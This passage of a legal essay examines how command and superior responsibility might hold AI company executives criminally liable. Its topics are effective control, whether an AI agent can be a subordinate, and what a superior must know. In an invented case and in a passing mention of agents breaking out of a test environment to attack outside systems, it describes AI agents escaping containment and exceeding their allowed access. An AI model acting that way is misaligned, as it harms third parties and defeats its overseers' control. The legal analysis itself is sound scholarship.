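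For an AI developer, the clause would exclude an employee who hacks a bank from home at night on a private laptop, but not a training run, an internal test or the release of a model, which are the company's core activities. Cases in between are difficult, such as an unapproved side project on the company's computers, where managers did not assign the work but do control the machines.

Article 28(b) is also hard to apply where staff have two bosses, because it requires both authority over the person and responsibility for the activity. Many technology companies split these between a line manager, who decides an engineer's pay and promotion, and a project lead, who decides what the engineer does that week. On a strict reading, each could claim that the other was the superior. A court would probably look for whoever could have stopped the work, and the person above both of them would usually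 meet both requirements. A domestic law could avoid this argument by requiring only control of the activity.

### Whether customary law covers civilian workplaces

Ronen (2021), in *Superior Responsibility of Civilians for International Crimes Committed in Civilian Settings*, argues that most of this case law is wrong to assume that the doctrine applies to civilians under customary law. She distinguishes civilians who lead a military organisation, such as defence ministers, from civilians who lead other civilians, such as company directors. Courts tend to treat the two alike. She finds that courts have rarely convicted civilians as superiors even in military settings, and that those convictions were generally secondary to convictions for direct involvement. The doctrine is even harder to apply in civilian settings because it is often unclear who is whose subordinate.

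International judges have repeatedly said that command responsibility covers civilian leaders as well as military commanders. In the extracts collected by the Case Matrix Network, the Čelebići appeal judges called the liability of military "and other superiors" well established in customary law, and they did not regard the liability of civilian leaders as controversial. *Command Responsibility of Civilian Superiors for Genocide* criticises the Musema judgment but treats it as certain that prosecutors can charge civilians under the doctrine. In 1947 American judges at Nuremberg convicted the steel magnate Friedrich Flick partly because a subordinate had sought more forced labour with his knowledge and approval, and the Čelebići trial judges later cited the case in support of civilian liability.

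None of this fully answers Ronen's point about settings. The Čelebići defendants were on trial over armed guards at a wartime prison. Flick had approved what his subordinate did, so he looks more like an accomplice than a negligent superior. Stahn, in *Liberals vs. Romantics*, accepts that company leaders can be liable as civilian superiors, but his example is private security companies, whose employees carry weapons. Practice favors Ronen's position on companies that are neither armed nor part of a war effort. Nahimana's conviction is the main precedent against her, but one case is weak evidence of a rule of customary law.

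The disagreement is less important for two reasons. First, the International Criminal Court applies Article 28(b), which expressly covers civilians, whether or not customary law does. Second, Ronen's conclusion is about the law as it stands. She thinks civilians should be subject to the doctrine as a matter of policy, and she regards Article 28's separate standards for soldiers and civilians as neither necessary nor workable. Someone who wants a domestic rule for executives could therefore accept her history and still cite her policy view in support.

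On 21 November 2024 the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister. Most of the allegations treat the two men as direct participants with others, but the judges relied on the civilian superior provision for the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians in Gaza. Israel rejects the allegations and the court's jurisdiction. In July 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrants while they considered a challenge to jurisdiction, and at the end of that year the warrants were still in force and neither man was in custody. A warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime. Even a conviction would do little to clarify how the provision applies to civilian workplaces, because both men are accused as civilian superiors of an army.

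### Who has control inside a frontier developer

Frontier developers publish documents that describe who decides what. These are a good starting point, but companies revise them often, and a court would want the version in force at the time and evidence that people followed it.

Effective control is easiest to show for the chief executive. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and accepts the remaining risk. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the equivalent decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. The officer also received staff reports of breaches of the policy. People with these powers can stop a project and outrank the staff who work on it,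 so they would find it hard to deny effective control unless staff had ignored their orders before. Several layers of management in between don't change this, because a superior can control subordinates through other subordinates.

A head of research is in a similar position towards the research division's staff, as long as the job includes the power to assign their work and to discipline them if they disobey. Some senior scientists have an impressive title but no such powers. Like Delalić, they would not count as superiors under the test.

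Safety committees vary so much in their powers that the name is little help in deciding whether their members count as superiors. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of staff, reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them, so the group has only influence. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above management and can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model. It has this power under commitments that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, when the company changed its corporate structure. But power over releases does not necessarily extend to a training run that causes harm months before any release. If it doesn't, a prosecutor would need to find authority over the training run elsewhere.

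Boards of directors usually have the strongest powers on paper, because they can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was returning and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The episode is evidence that the board's formal authority was greater than its actual control. Meta's share structure creates a similar gap, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and the other directors could not remove him against his will.

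A single director also has only one vote. He or she can ask questions, call for a decision or resign, which is roughly what Hirota could do in the Japanese cabinet. The judges in the IG Farben case applied a narrower test than effective control. In a passage that Stahn reproduces, they required proof that each defendant took part in the crime or that, "being aware thereof, he authorized or approved it". That test leaves out a director who never asked what was happening. Effective control would in principle include such a director, but only one who could have won over the board or who had some separate authority over the work. An executive chair might meet that condition, but an outside director who attends a few meetings a year probably would not.

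Whether contractors' staff count as subordinates depends on the arrangement. Some work at the developer's premises, on its systems and under its managers, and may in practice be its subordinates. An outside firm that runs security tests, as some did in 2026, has its own managers, who can supervise and dismiss its staff. The developer can end the contract or withdraw access to the model, but whether that amounts to effective control would depend on how closely it directed the work. A person can also have more than one superior. In the judgment from the Judiciary of Rwanda, the court criticised a commander for leaving the punishment of gendarmes who killed to someone who had not deployed them, and for not even asking for an investigation. A developer that directs a contractor's staff every day could expect similar criticism if it said that discipline was the contractor's responsibility.

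A developer's customers are outside its hierarchy. The developer can sometimes prevent a crime by suspending an account, but like the police officer in the Halilović judgment, it has no authority over the customer's conduct in general. Similarly, a cloud provider that could switch off the developer's computers has no general authority over the developer. Domestic law may well impose duties on people who supply dangerous products or services, but these duties do not depend on a relationship of superior and subordinate.

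Developers have the least control over people who download a model after its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been released. The developer cannot dismiss these people, see what they are doing or take the weights back, so treating them as subordinates would make the effective control test a legal fiction. Executives do control the decision to release the weights, and any case against them would have to be about that decision.

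### The research lead's superiors

In the invented case, it is fairly clear who counts as the research lead's superior under the effective control test. This leaves aside whether she has committed any crime and whether an AI agent could be a subordinate.

The research lead reports to the vice president, who can tell her to disconnect the model, take her off the project and start disciplinary proceedings. The vice president is therefore her superior. The training was her job, so the requirement in Article 28(b)(ii) would be met too. The chief executive is also her superior, through the vice president. The test result missing from the monthly dashboard makes no difference at this stage, because it concerns what the chief executive knew, and a person can have full control over work without knowing how it is going. The research lead is the superior of any engineers she directs on the training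 run.

Individually, the directors are probably not her superiors. The board could in theory have ordered the chief executive to stop the run, but nothing in the example suggests that it dealt with individual runs, and only 20 days passed before the damage. The result would be different for a founder on the board who regularly gave research staff orders that they obeyed.

Suppose the company also has a safety team that reviewed the test and an infrastructure manager who could have cut the internet connection. If the safety team could only advise, it had influence but not control. If written policy let the team order a halt, and research staff had obeyed such orders before, its head would be much more likely to count as a superior, at least for dangerous runs. The infrastructure manager had the technical means to prevent the damage and might deserve blame for not using them, but was not above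 the research lead and could not discipline her.

The answer about the vice president assumes that the powers in the job description were real. If the vice president had tried to stop an earlier run and the chief executive had let the research lead continue, a court might find that only the chief executive had effective control over the research lead.

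## Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate

The guards, soldiers and factory workers in the decided cases were all people. The research lead in the invented case is also a person, but the model did the damage. If the law could treat the model as the subordinate, prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee between it and the executives.

Under current law, an AI agent cannot be a subordinate for the purposes of command responsibility, mainly because the doctrine requires an underlying crime. A crime normally consists of a prohibited act and a guilty mind. A soldier whose rifle goes off by accident and kills a civilian, for example, has not committed a war crime, because he did not mean to shoot. International law does not treat AI systems as persons, so an agent cannot supply the guilty mind. It can do something that would be criminal if a person did it, without anyone having committed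 a crime. If no human had the required state of mind, executives cannot be held liable under the doctrine, however careless they were.

In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) distinguishes crimes committed with AI from crimes committed by AI. In one of his examples, a state's cyber specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals. This is a crime with AI, and the specialist is as guilty as if he had used a gun. In a crime by AI, the system acts autonomously and unpredictably, and the harm is hard to trace to any person's wrongful act. If nobody can trace it, some scholars call the event a "hard AI crime", although on the usual view it is not a crime at all.

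Another of his examples falls in between. A general sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and the weapon destroys a school. Accidents at AI companies would probably resemble this case more than the sabotage, because staff rarely want the harm but may well know about the risk.

Some countries convict companies even though companies, too, have no minds. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, points out that American law convicts them for what human employees did on their behalf, and that penalties such as losing a licence also affect the company's managers. She argues that reprogramming or switching off a machine achieves hardly any of the usual aims of punishment.

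### Control over a weapon and control over a person

Spadaro also argues that an autonomous weapon could not be a subordinate even if the problem of the guilty mind disappeared, because controlling a tool differs in kind from controlling a person. She reviews the signs of effective control from the Bemba trial. Some, such as promotion, discipline and shared ideology, make sense only for people. Others also fit a machine, since a commander can withdraw an autonomous weapon or limit where it operates. But a commander can do the same with artillery, which nobody considers a subordinate.

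Her argument about delegation is stronger. When an officer delegates a task to another person, that person takes on some of the responsibility and can be blamed for doing it badly, while the officer keeps a duty to oversee them. A machine cannot take on responsibility, so an officer who launches one has not handed the decision to anyone and should answer for the launch as his own act.

She adds that a superior must be able to punish subordinates or report them to the authorities, and nobody can do either to a machine. This argument is less convincing, because the test for effective control is the ability to prevent *or* punish, and someone who can switch off an agent has an excellent means of prevention. The doctrine fits machines badly because they cannot be punished, but someone may still control them.

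Unlike a howitzer, an AI agent chooses its own steps, and this affects how people see it. Spadaro cites research in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but their impression doesn't change the weapon's legal status.

### Proposals to treat machines as subordinates

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that an autonomous cyber weapon can be a military commander's subordinate. Soldiers make their own decisions too, but within a system that gives them objectives, monitors them and corrects them. A cyber weapon can operate within the same system, with the commander controlling it by technical rather than personal means. Whether that control is effective depends on how people programmed the weapon and whether the commander can monitor and override it.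 A commander can't court-martial software, so the paper interprets the duty to "repress" crimes as including a duty to patch a defective weapon or withdraw it.

Those who think a machine can be a subordinate still need an underlying crime. According to Spadaro, they argue that the prohibited act is enough, and rely on the distinction between justifications and excuses. A soldier who kills in self-defence has a justification, which makes the killing lawful, so his superior has no crime to answer for. A soldier with a serious mental disorder may have an excuse, which means that he is not to blame but the killing is still unlawful. Scholars such as Meloni think that a superior who failed to prevent such a killing can still be liable. On this view, a machine that attacks civilians is in much the same position as the soldier with an excuse.

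Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine can never form a guilty mind. Her reply seems right under existing law. Many excuses also presuppose the intent that a machine lacks. A soldier who shoots a prisoner because someone is threatening to kill him, for example, still intends to shoot. If the prohibited act were always enough to establish command responsibility, a commander could be convicted over an accident that none of his subordinates had intended or foreseen, as long as he should have known it was coming.

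Even if courts accepted the proposal, it would do less to regulate AI companies than its title suggests. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude manufacturers and developers, who in their view have no command relationship with the weapon, and they would treat an outside programmer as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances. A company that runs its own agents is closer to a commander than to a manufacturer. But Buchan and Tsagourias also exclude "rogue" weapons, which pursue a goal outside the framework of command, because the commander no longer has effective control. They do not count a weapon as rogue if it carries out an order wrongly because it misreads information. This distinction is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent that breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, could be pursuing its assigned task by forbidden means or pursuing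 something else. If it counts as rogue, the superior escapes liability in the kind of case that worries people most.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that judges should adapt the existing doctrine without waiting for a new treaty. They write about decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a human to approve. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. They propose that courts treat such systems as "digital subordinates". A commander would have to intervene when the systems go wrong and "train" them, which means making sure that people design, test and update them properly. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for a system, because the system itself is not sentient and does not decide autonomously. Scharf and Bazzy reject strict liability.

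Scharf and Bazzy's list of commanders is much longer than the one in the cyber weapons proposal. Developers, procurement officers and operators would all count, because they influence which targets the system recommends. The argument has some appeal. According to press reports they cite, Israeli analysts often spent only about twenty seconds on each target Lavender identified. If human approval is that brief, blaming only the analyst overlooks the people who designed the process.

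But the Čelebići appeal judges refused to accept influence as a substitute for control. A developer who chose the training data two years ago may have influenced every recommendation without being able to stop a strike. The proposal also relies on the "should have known" standard, which the Rome Statute does not apply to civilian superiors, and most developers are civilians. The idea is also hard to apply to AI agents. With a decision-support system, a human approves each strike and may already be a guilty subordinate, so courts have less need to treat the system as one. An agent that acts without approval is a harder case, and there one can no longer claim that the system does not decide autonomously.

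The same article proposes a second concept, the "digital co-perpetrator", under which people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous AI system could be accessories to the crimes that result. It draws on the International Criminal Court's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped arm the attackers of the village of Bogoro. But humans committed the crimes in that case. Coco observes that the provision used against Katanga refers to a "group of persons" acting with a common purpose, and would be difficult to apply if an AI system acted without clear human direction.

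Coco largely agrees with Spadaro on superior responsibility. He regards AI systems as tools, and thinks it is unclear whether the doctrine could cover the general in his example, because the weapon has no criminal intent. He also notes that effective control is harder to prove when a system operates beyond real-time oversight. A superior can still be liable for how human subordinates use AI.

### Charging the person who deployed the agent

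The simplest way to hold a human criminally responsible is to treat the agent as a tool and charge whoever deployed it. Prosecutors then have to prove that this person brought about the prohibited result by using the agent and had the state of mind the offence requires. They do not have to prove a relationship between a superior and a subordinate. Some scholars would instead say that the deployer committed the crime "through another person", a category in the Rome Statute that covers the use of an innocent human being. Coco disagrees because an AI system is not a person, but the deployer would be guilty as a perpetrator either way.

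The difficulty is usually the state of mind. Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless the rules for a particular crime set a different standard. For a result such as civilian deaths, the accused must mean to cause it or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". In the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the International Criminal Court's appeal judges interpreted the second condition in 2014 as requiring virtual certainty.

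Under that standard, the general who sent the unreliable weapon into the city is probably not guilty. He knew it might hit civilians, but not that it almost certainly would. He was reckless, meaning he consciously took a serious and unjustified risk. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and Coco thinks the general could be convicted under that rule. Negligence, where a person fails to notice a risk they should have noticed, is generally not enough for a war crime under either approach.

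Virtual certainty may be easier to prove against an AI company than against the general, because companies can run agents many times. Suppose an agent breaks into outside systems in 2% of test runs. Someone who starts one run can reasonably expect no break-in. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is about 87% over 100 runs and nearly 100% over 1,000. A court might refuse to add up the risks, since each run is a separate decision. But someone who approves all 1,000 runs at once could not easily claim to have been unsure whether a break-in would occur.

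In the invented case, the research lead knew from the test that the model was capable of serious hacking, which is different from knowing that it would hack anyone. She was arguably reckless when she left the internet connection open, but she does not seem to have been virtually certain of damage. Article 30 governs the International Criminal Court, and national legislatures can set a lower standard for their own offences, so her guilt under domestic law would depend on whether an offence covers reckless damage of this kind. The case against her would be stronger if she had watched the attack begin and let it continue. Coco notes that a person who has a legal duty to stop an AI system and deliberately fails to may be guilty of committing the crime by omission.

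Knowledge may also be spread across several people, which Coco calls part of the "problem of many hands". If one engineer saw the test result and another opened the internet connection, neither may have had the state of mind the offence requires.

An executive can be charged as a deployer only if the executive took part. A chief executive who personally approves a model's release may count as a deployer. The chief executive in the hypothetical case did not approve the training run, so would not count as one.

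### Treating the deployer as the subordinate

The executive can be charged as the superior of the person who deployed the agent. Superior responsibility already works this way, and both Spadaro and Coco accept that it can apply when the subordinate's crime involves AI. Prosecutors have to prove the whole case against the deployer, and then prove the executive's knowledge, failure to act and control over the deployer.

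This route therefore fails whenever the deployer is innocent, apart from the disputed cases of excuse. Spadaro concludes that if a system is so autonomous that its operator could not form the required intent, the operator's superior is not responsible either. A military commander can be convicted because he should have known about a crime, but there is usually no crime unless the soldier acted with intent and knowledge. The operator's ignorance may thus, perversely, protect a superior who was far more careless. The same would be true in a company whose staff did not understand the agents they were running.

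An executive could not safely exploit this by hiding test results from staff. If an employee deployed an agent without knowing about the danger, prosecutors could argue that the executive committed the crime through an innocent person. But they would have to prove the executive's intent and knowledge under Article 30, which is harder than proving that a superior ignored clear warnings.

Repeated incidents improve the prosecution's chances. Spadaro says that the first malfunction of an autonomous weapon may not be anyone's crime, but it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If the operator uses the weapon again with the required state of mind, a superior who knew or should have known and did nothing can be liable. Incident reports could put people at AI companies on notice in the same way. But one failure by an agent does not make another virtually certain, so a second accident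 might still not be a crime under Article 30.

Spadaro points to further difficulties when the subordinate is a developer rather than an operator. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer's work caused the war crime and was connected to an armed conflict, although the developer may have finished the work before the conflict began.

In the invented case, the outcome under a domestic rule of this form would depend on how the law defined the research lead's offence. If the law punished recklessly causing damage to computers, her decision to leave the connection open might be enough, and the weekly summaries would then be important evidence against the vice president. If the law required intent, the case against the research lead would fail, and so would the case against the vice president.

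### Creating a duty to supervise agents

A legislature could remove the need to find a guilty subordinate by making it an offence to fail to supervise an AI agent. Coco raises a version of this idea, saying that if superior responsibility is a separate offence of failing to act, it could develop into a broader duty to take feasible measures against certain crimes, even where AI systems are involved. He warns that this could require significant legal development.

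Treating command responsibility as the commander's own dereliction, as Buchan and Tsagourias prefer, would not be enough to cover AI agents, because the dereliction they describe is still a failure to prevent or repress crimes. If an agent cannot commit a crime, a commander has not failed to prevent one. The legislature would have to replace the subordinate's crime with something an agent can do, such as causing a specified kind of damage, much as Slabe's proposal does for companies.

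The wording of the rule would determine what prosecutors had to prove. They would presumably need to show that the executive had the power to stop or restrict the agent and failed to take reasonable measures. The legislature would also have to decide whether the executive must have known about the danger and whether harm must occur. The deployer's state of mind would no longer matter. Article 30 would matter only if the rule became part of the Rome Statute and the drafters kept the article's default mental requirement.

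This route is most open to objection on fairness. Spadaro doubts that changing superior responsibility is either necessary or useful. She fears that anyone in "putative control" of a machine would always be liable as a superior, contrary to the principle of no punishment without fault. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over each system to be directly responsible for what it does, since that person's superiors could then be liable in the ordinary way. Her objection is strong against a rule that infers guilt from the executive's position and the damage, but much weaker against one that requires proof that the executive knew of a specific danger and could have acted.

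A badly drafted duty could also fail when an agent escapes human control. If executives were liable only when they could have stopped the agent at the moment of the damage, they would often escape liability, and a company could benefit from building an agent it could not stop. The duty would have to cover the decisions to start the agent and keep it running. Buchan and Tsagourias make a similar point about knowledge when they say that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they have no control over.

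Under such a rule, prosecutors could charge the vice president in the invented case without proving that the research lead was guilty of anything. But if the rule required actual knowledge of the danger, it would probably not cover the chief executive, whose dashboard did not show the test result.

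## What a superior must know or find out

The chief executive in the invented case could have stopped the training run but never saw the test result. Whether that ignorance is a defence depends on how much the law requires a superior to know. International courts have used four standards, listed here from hardest to easiest for prosecutors to prove: actual knowledge, conscious disregard, had reason to know, and should have known.

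Under all four, the required knowledge is of a crime that subordinates have committed, are committing or are about to commit. Knowing that the work is hazardous is not enough. If a domestic rule based liability on harm, its drafters would have to choose something else for the executive to know about, such as a model's ability to break into computers, and decide how precisely the executive must know it.

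### Actual knowledge

Judges have to infer what a superior knew from the circumstances unless prosecutors have direct evidence, such as a report he answered or a witness who briefed him. When the International Criminal Court (2009) confirmed the charges against Jean-Pierre Bemba, the Congolese militia leader, it listed circumstances that earlier tribunals had relied on, including the number of crimes, how widespread they were, how long they went on, where the commander was and how he could communicate. A working reporting system also counts, because it makes it more likely that news of the crimes reached the commander. The Case Matrix Network adds his visits to front lines and detention centres, and does not treat high rank alone as sufficient evidence.

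The Rwanda tribunal used this kind of reasoning against Édouard Karemera, a leading politician in the governing party. The judges found the massacres "so widespread and public" that he could not have been unaware of them. The Case Matrix Network's *The perpetrator either knew or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated* reproduces the passage.

That inference works for atrocities that go on for weeks in public. An AI accident may be a single event on remote servers that is over in hours, and its scale is weak evidence of what executives knew beforehand. But a company keeps far better records than a militia. Message archives, document access logs and meeting notes can show who opened a test report and when, so a prosecutor might have to infer less about what an executive knew than about what a commander knew.

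### Conscious disregard

Under the Rome Statute, a civilian superior who did not know of subordinates' crimes can be liable only if he or she "consciously disregarded" information that "clearly indicated" them. Hints and rumours are not enough. The superior also seems to need to have been aware of having the information, so an executive who missed an email among hundreds would probably have a defence, but one who saw the subject line and decided not to open it probably would not.

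The best-known ruling on civilians came from the Rwanda tribunal, whose statute set a single standard, "had reason to know", for all superiors. In 1999 the tribunal convicted Clément Kayishema, the prefect of Kibuye in western Rwanda. The trial judges applied the new Rome Statute's wording to him because they did not think a civilian superior had to keep track of everything that everyone under his control was doing. But they loosened that wording by ruling that it was enough if he consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes "or put him on notice" of them.

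The Kayishema formula mixes two standards, because information can put someone on notice without clearly indicating anything. The tribunal's appeal judges applied the ordinary "had reason to know" test to civilians such as the mayor Ignace Bagilishema and the radio founder Ferdinand Nahimana, and did not develop the formula. Kayishema is better authority for the point that civilians need not monitor everything than for any particular threshold.

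### Had reason to know

The main ruling on this standard is the 2001 appeal judgment in the Čelebići prison camp case. Prosecutors argued that a superior had reason to know of crimes if he had information that put him on notice, or if he lacked that information because he had seriously neglected his duty to obtain it. The ICTY appeal judges accepted only the first ground. They said the tribunal's statute punished superiors for failing to act on what they knew, and did not make neglecting to find out a separate offence. A commander who set up no monitoring system might face military discipline, but would not necessarily be guilty of a crime.

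This was hard to reconcile with the postwar cases, where judges had more than once told a defendant that he had a duty to know. The appeal judges reviewed these cases and found that the defendants had been on notice anyway. Karl Mummenthey, an SS officer who managed businesses that used concentration camp labour, pleaded ignorance of the conditions, but the evidence showed that he knew. The steel manufacturer Hermann Röchling had toured his plants and could not have missed the prisoners' uniforms. Robinson (2020), in *Exploring justice in extreme cases*, interprets the same cases differently, finding that postwar courts almost universally refused to let a commander plead ignorance caused by his own criminal neglect. The appeal judges seem right about Mummenthey and Röchling. Their reading is less convincing for Admiral Toyoda's trial, where the tribunal said in general terms that a commander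 had to use ordinary diligence to learn of crimes.

The Čelebići judges rejected a general duty to seek information, but they set a low bar for the information that obliges a superior to inquire. It can be written or oral, and it does not have to come through a formal reporting system or describe a crime. One of their examples is a commander who hears that some of his soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The superior does not have to have read the information, as long as someone provided it or it was available to him.

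Later appeal judges ruled on how alarming and how specific the information must be. The IRMCT, the UN body that took over the two tribunals' remaining work, collects their rulings in *Had reason to know standard*. Pavle Strugar was a Yugoslav general whose forces shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. The trial judges found that before the attack he knew of a real risk that his artillery would shell the town unlawfully, as it had done before, but they thought the law required a strong risk or a substantial likelihood. In 2008 the appeal judges held that this was a mistake and that information about a risk is enough if it is alarming enough to justify further inquiry.

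The superior of someone who deploys an AI agent can therefore be on notice of a mere risk, although the deployer may have to be virtually certain of the harm to be guilty of an international crime.

In 2003, appeal judges held that a prison warden who knows of beatings does not automatically have reason to know of torture. The case concerned Milorad Krnojelac, who ran a prison in the Bosnian town of Foča. Beating a prisoner is cruel treatment, but it becomes torture only if the guard does it for a prohibited purpose, such as extracting a confession. The warden therefore needs some information, however general, that alerts him to that purpose. The judges also held that the separate pieces of information Krnojelac had received, taken together, should have alerted him to the risk of murders in the prison, and that he should at least have investigated.

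The Krnojelac ruling matters for dangerous research because the danger often comes from a combination of facts. A test may show that a model can break into computers, and another document may show that it has an internet connection. Whether an executive who sees only the test result has notice of the danger depends on what else the executive knows, for example that models in training usually have internet access.

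A superior who learns of a crime and punishes nobody may also have reason to expect another. The appeal judges in the Hadžihasanović case accepted this in 2008, but said it depended on the circumstances. In Nahimana's case, the appeal judges dismissed the argument that Rwanda's information ministry had complained about his station's broadcasts without calling them criminal, because he could still see a significant risk of incitement. By the same reasoning, an engineer's warning to a manager about a model can count even if it cites no statute.

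### Should have known

The Rome Statute applies this standard only to military commanders and people who effectively act as such. In the Bemba case, the International Criminal Court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009) interpreted the standard as a form of negligence, a lower degree of fault than the intent and knowledge that the statute normally requires. The judges held that a commander must take active steps to find out what his troops are doing, whether or not any information about crimes has reached him.

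Prosecutors first tried to show that Bemba was a co-perpetrator who knew his troops would commit crimes in the Central African Republic. The judges thought the evidence showed at most that he foresaw the possibility of crimes and accepted it, which was not enough for co-perpetration. They let the case go forward under command responsibility instead.

International Justice Monitor published a sharp criticism of the decision. The judges had explained "should have known" by quoting a trial judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal, in the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, without mentioning that the appeal judges had rejected that passage in 2004. The criticism of their research is fair, but it weakens their conclusion less, because the Blaškić appeal was about the words "had reason to know" and they were interpreting a treaty that says "should have known". A legal analysis in the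 Legal Tools Database argues that the drafters of Article 28(a) deliberately went beyond customary law and replaced a passive standard of notice with an active duty to find out.

Some lawyers think the two standards amount to the same thing. *"Reason to know" in the international law of command responsibility* (2022) argues that a commander should have known of a crime whenever he had reason to know of it, and that he had reason to know whenever ordinary supervision would have produced the warning signs. The Čelebići judges would disagree with the second step, because in their view the warning signs must already exist and be available. The two standards lead to the same result if a report is sitting in the superior's inbox, but to different results if there is no report because the superior never asked for one.

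Bemba's case did not settle whether a commander may rely on incomplete reports. He was in Congo during the campaign, and International Justice Monitor (2010) expected his lawyers to argue that he had met his duty by receiving regular reports, which happened to leave out the crimes. The chief executive in the invented case would say much the same about the monthly dashboard. In 2016 the trial judges found that Bemba had actually known of the crimes, so they did not have to decide the question.

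### Why the Rome Statute is more lenient to civilians

The judges in the 2009 decision said that the drafters had wanted to treat commanders more strictly than civilian superiors, and that the nature of a commander's responsibility justified this. The United States had proposed the separate standards at the Rome conference in 1998. Its delegate argued that a military commander is in charge of an inherently lethal force and can punish subordinates through a disciplinary system, while a civilian superior typically runs a bureaucracy and in most countries has no comparable power to punish.

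These reasons concern danger and control, and neither depends on whether the superior is in the military. A person who sends out armed men should expect that some of them may commit crimes, so it is reasonable to require him to check. The head of a tax office has no such reason to suspect the staff. If training a frontier model is more like running a tax office, the civilian standard is right for AI executives. If it is more like handling explosives, the American delegate's argument supports a duty to inquire, at least for training runs that could do serious damage. The argument about discipline is weaker for AI companies than for most civilian workplaces, because executives can cut off a researcher's computing resources.

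A negligence standard that covered a whole company would still go too far. Most of a frontier developer's staff sell subscriptions, write documentation or fix billing errors, and a chief executive who doesn't know what they are working on has not neglected anything important. A legislature could limit the duty to find out to listed activities, such as training runs above a certain level of capability.

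It is also unclear whether the lenient standard makes civilian superiors much harder to convict in practice, a question Levine raises in *The Doctrine of Command Responsibility and Its Application to Superior Civilian Leadership*. The difference may be small in an organisation that writes everything down, because information that clearly indicated the danger may well exist, and logs may show who looked at it. The standard matters most when the executive received no information.

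### Executives who arrange not to be told

One objection is that if executives were liable only for what reached them, the law would discourage the oversight it is supposed to produce, because a prudent executive would make sure that little information reached them. An executive who asked for detailed test results every week would take on legal risk, while a less careful colleague who read only a one-page dashboard would stay safe.

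The objection is strongest against actual knowledge, and still strong against conscious disregard and "had reason to know", because under those standards an executive can avoid liability by cutting off the information at its source. It fails against "should have known", because under that standard neglecting to ask is the fault. This is one reason Robinson defends the negligence standard for commanders. He argues that a commander who does no monitoring because he cares so little about civilians may show more contempt for them than one who monitors, learns of a risk and hopes for the best.

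Defenders of the stricter standards usually reply that courts can deal with deliberate ignorance directly, through the idea of wilful blindness. Many legal systems treat a person who suspects the truth and avoids confirming it much like a person who knows it. The Čelebići appeal judges similarly said that courts may presume knowledge if a superior "had the means to obtain the knowledge but deliberately refrained from doing so". According to the Case Matrix Network, trial judges at the same tribunal adopted this presumption in the case of the Bosnian Serb politician Milomir Stakić, but those in three later cases held that courts could not presume actual knowledge. The International Criminal Court took the latter position in 2009.

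The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because a court that refuses to presume knowledge can still infer it. A superior's efforts to avoid a report are good evidence that he guessed what it contained, and they would often also amount to conscious disregard. *Reason to know* goes further and argues that excusing wilful blindness would contradict the plain words of Additional Protocol I.

Wilful blindness, though, requires that the person already suspect something. The US Supreme Court described the American rule, which comes from criminal law, in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A chief executive who hears that a cyber test went badly and tells staff to keep the figures out of email would probably meet both conditions. One who set up a short monthly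 dashboard two years ago because long reports are tedious would meet neither, even if the dashboard was a poor way to run a dangerous laboratory.

The other reply is to require executives to build reporting channels and to make failing to build them a separate offence. An executive would commit it by running specified dangerous work without a system that brings serious warnings to someone with the power to stop the work. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the executive knew about any particular danger, or that anybody had been hurt. The law already contains weaker versions of this idea. The Čelebići judges accepted that neglecting to monitor could be a disciplinary matter for a soldier. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, but the usual remedy is a civil suit on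 the company's behalf.

This second reply seems to me*—*

on balance*—*the better one, because it punishes the poor dashboard for what it is and does not pretend that the executive knew about the damage. It also makes the other standards work better, since an executive who receives warnings is on notice. Its weakness is that a company can comply on paper. Staff could protect themselves by forwarding everything, and an executive with four hundred alerts a day is hardly better informed than one with none. A sensible rule would say which events staff must report, to whom and how quickly.

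### What a company's documents can prove

Frontier developers write a good deal about the dangers of their models. This writing may help to show what the company knew, but a case against an executive needs evidence that the information reached that person.

Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, are usually the earliest evidence. Some results resemble the Čelebići judges' example of the violent soldier more closely than others. A test showing that a model *can* hack is more like a report that a soldier is a good shot, while one in which the model tries to break out of its environment without being asked is closer to a report that he is violent. Evidence that a model can hack becomes alarming when the executive also knows that a safeguard is missing.

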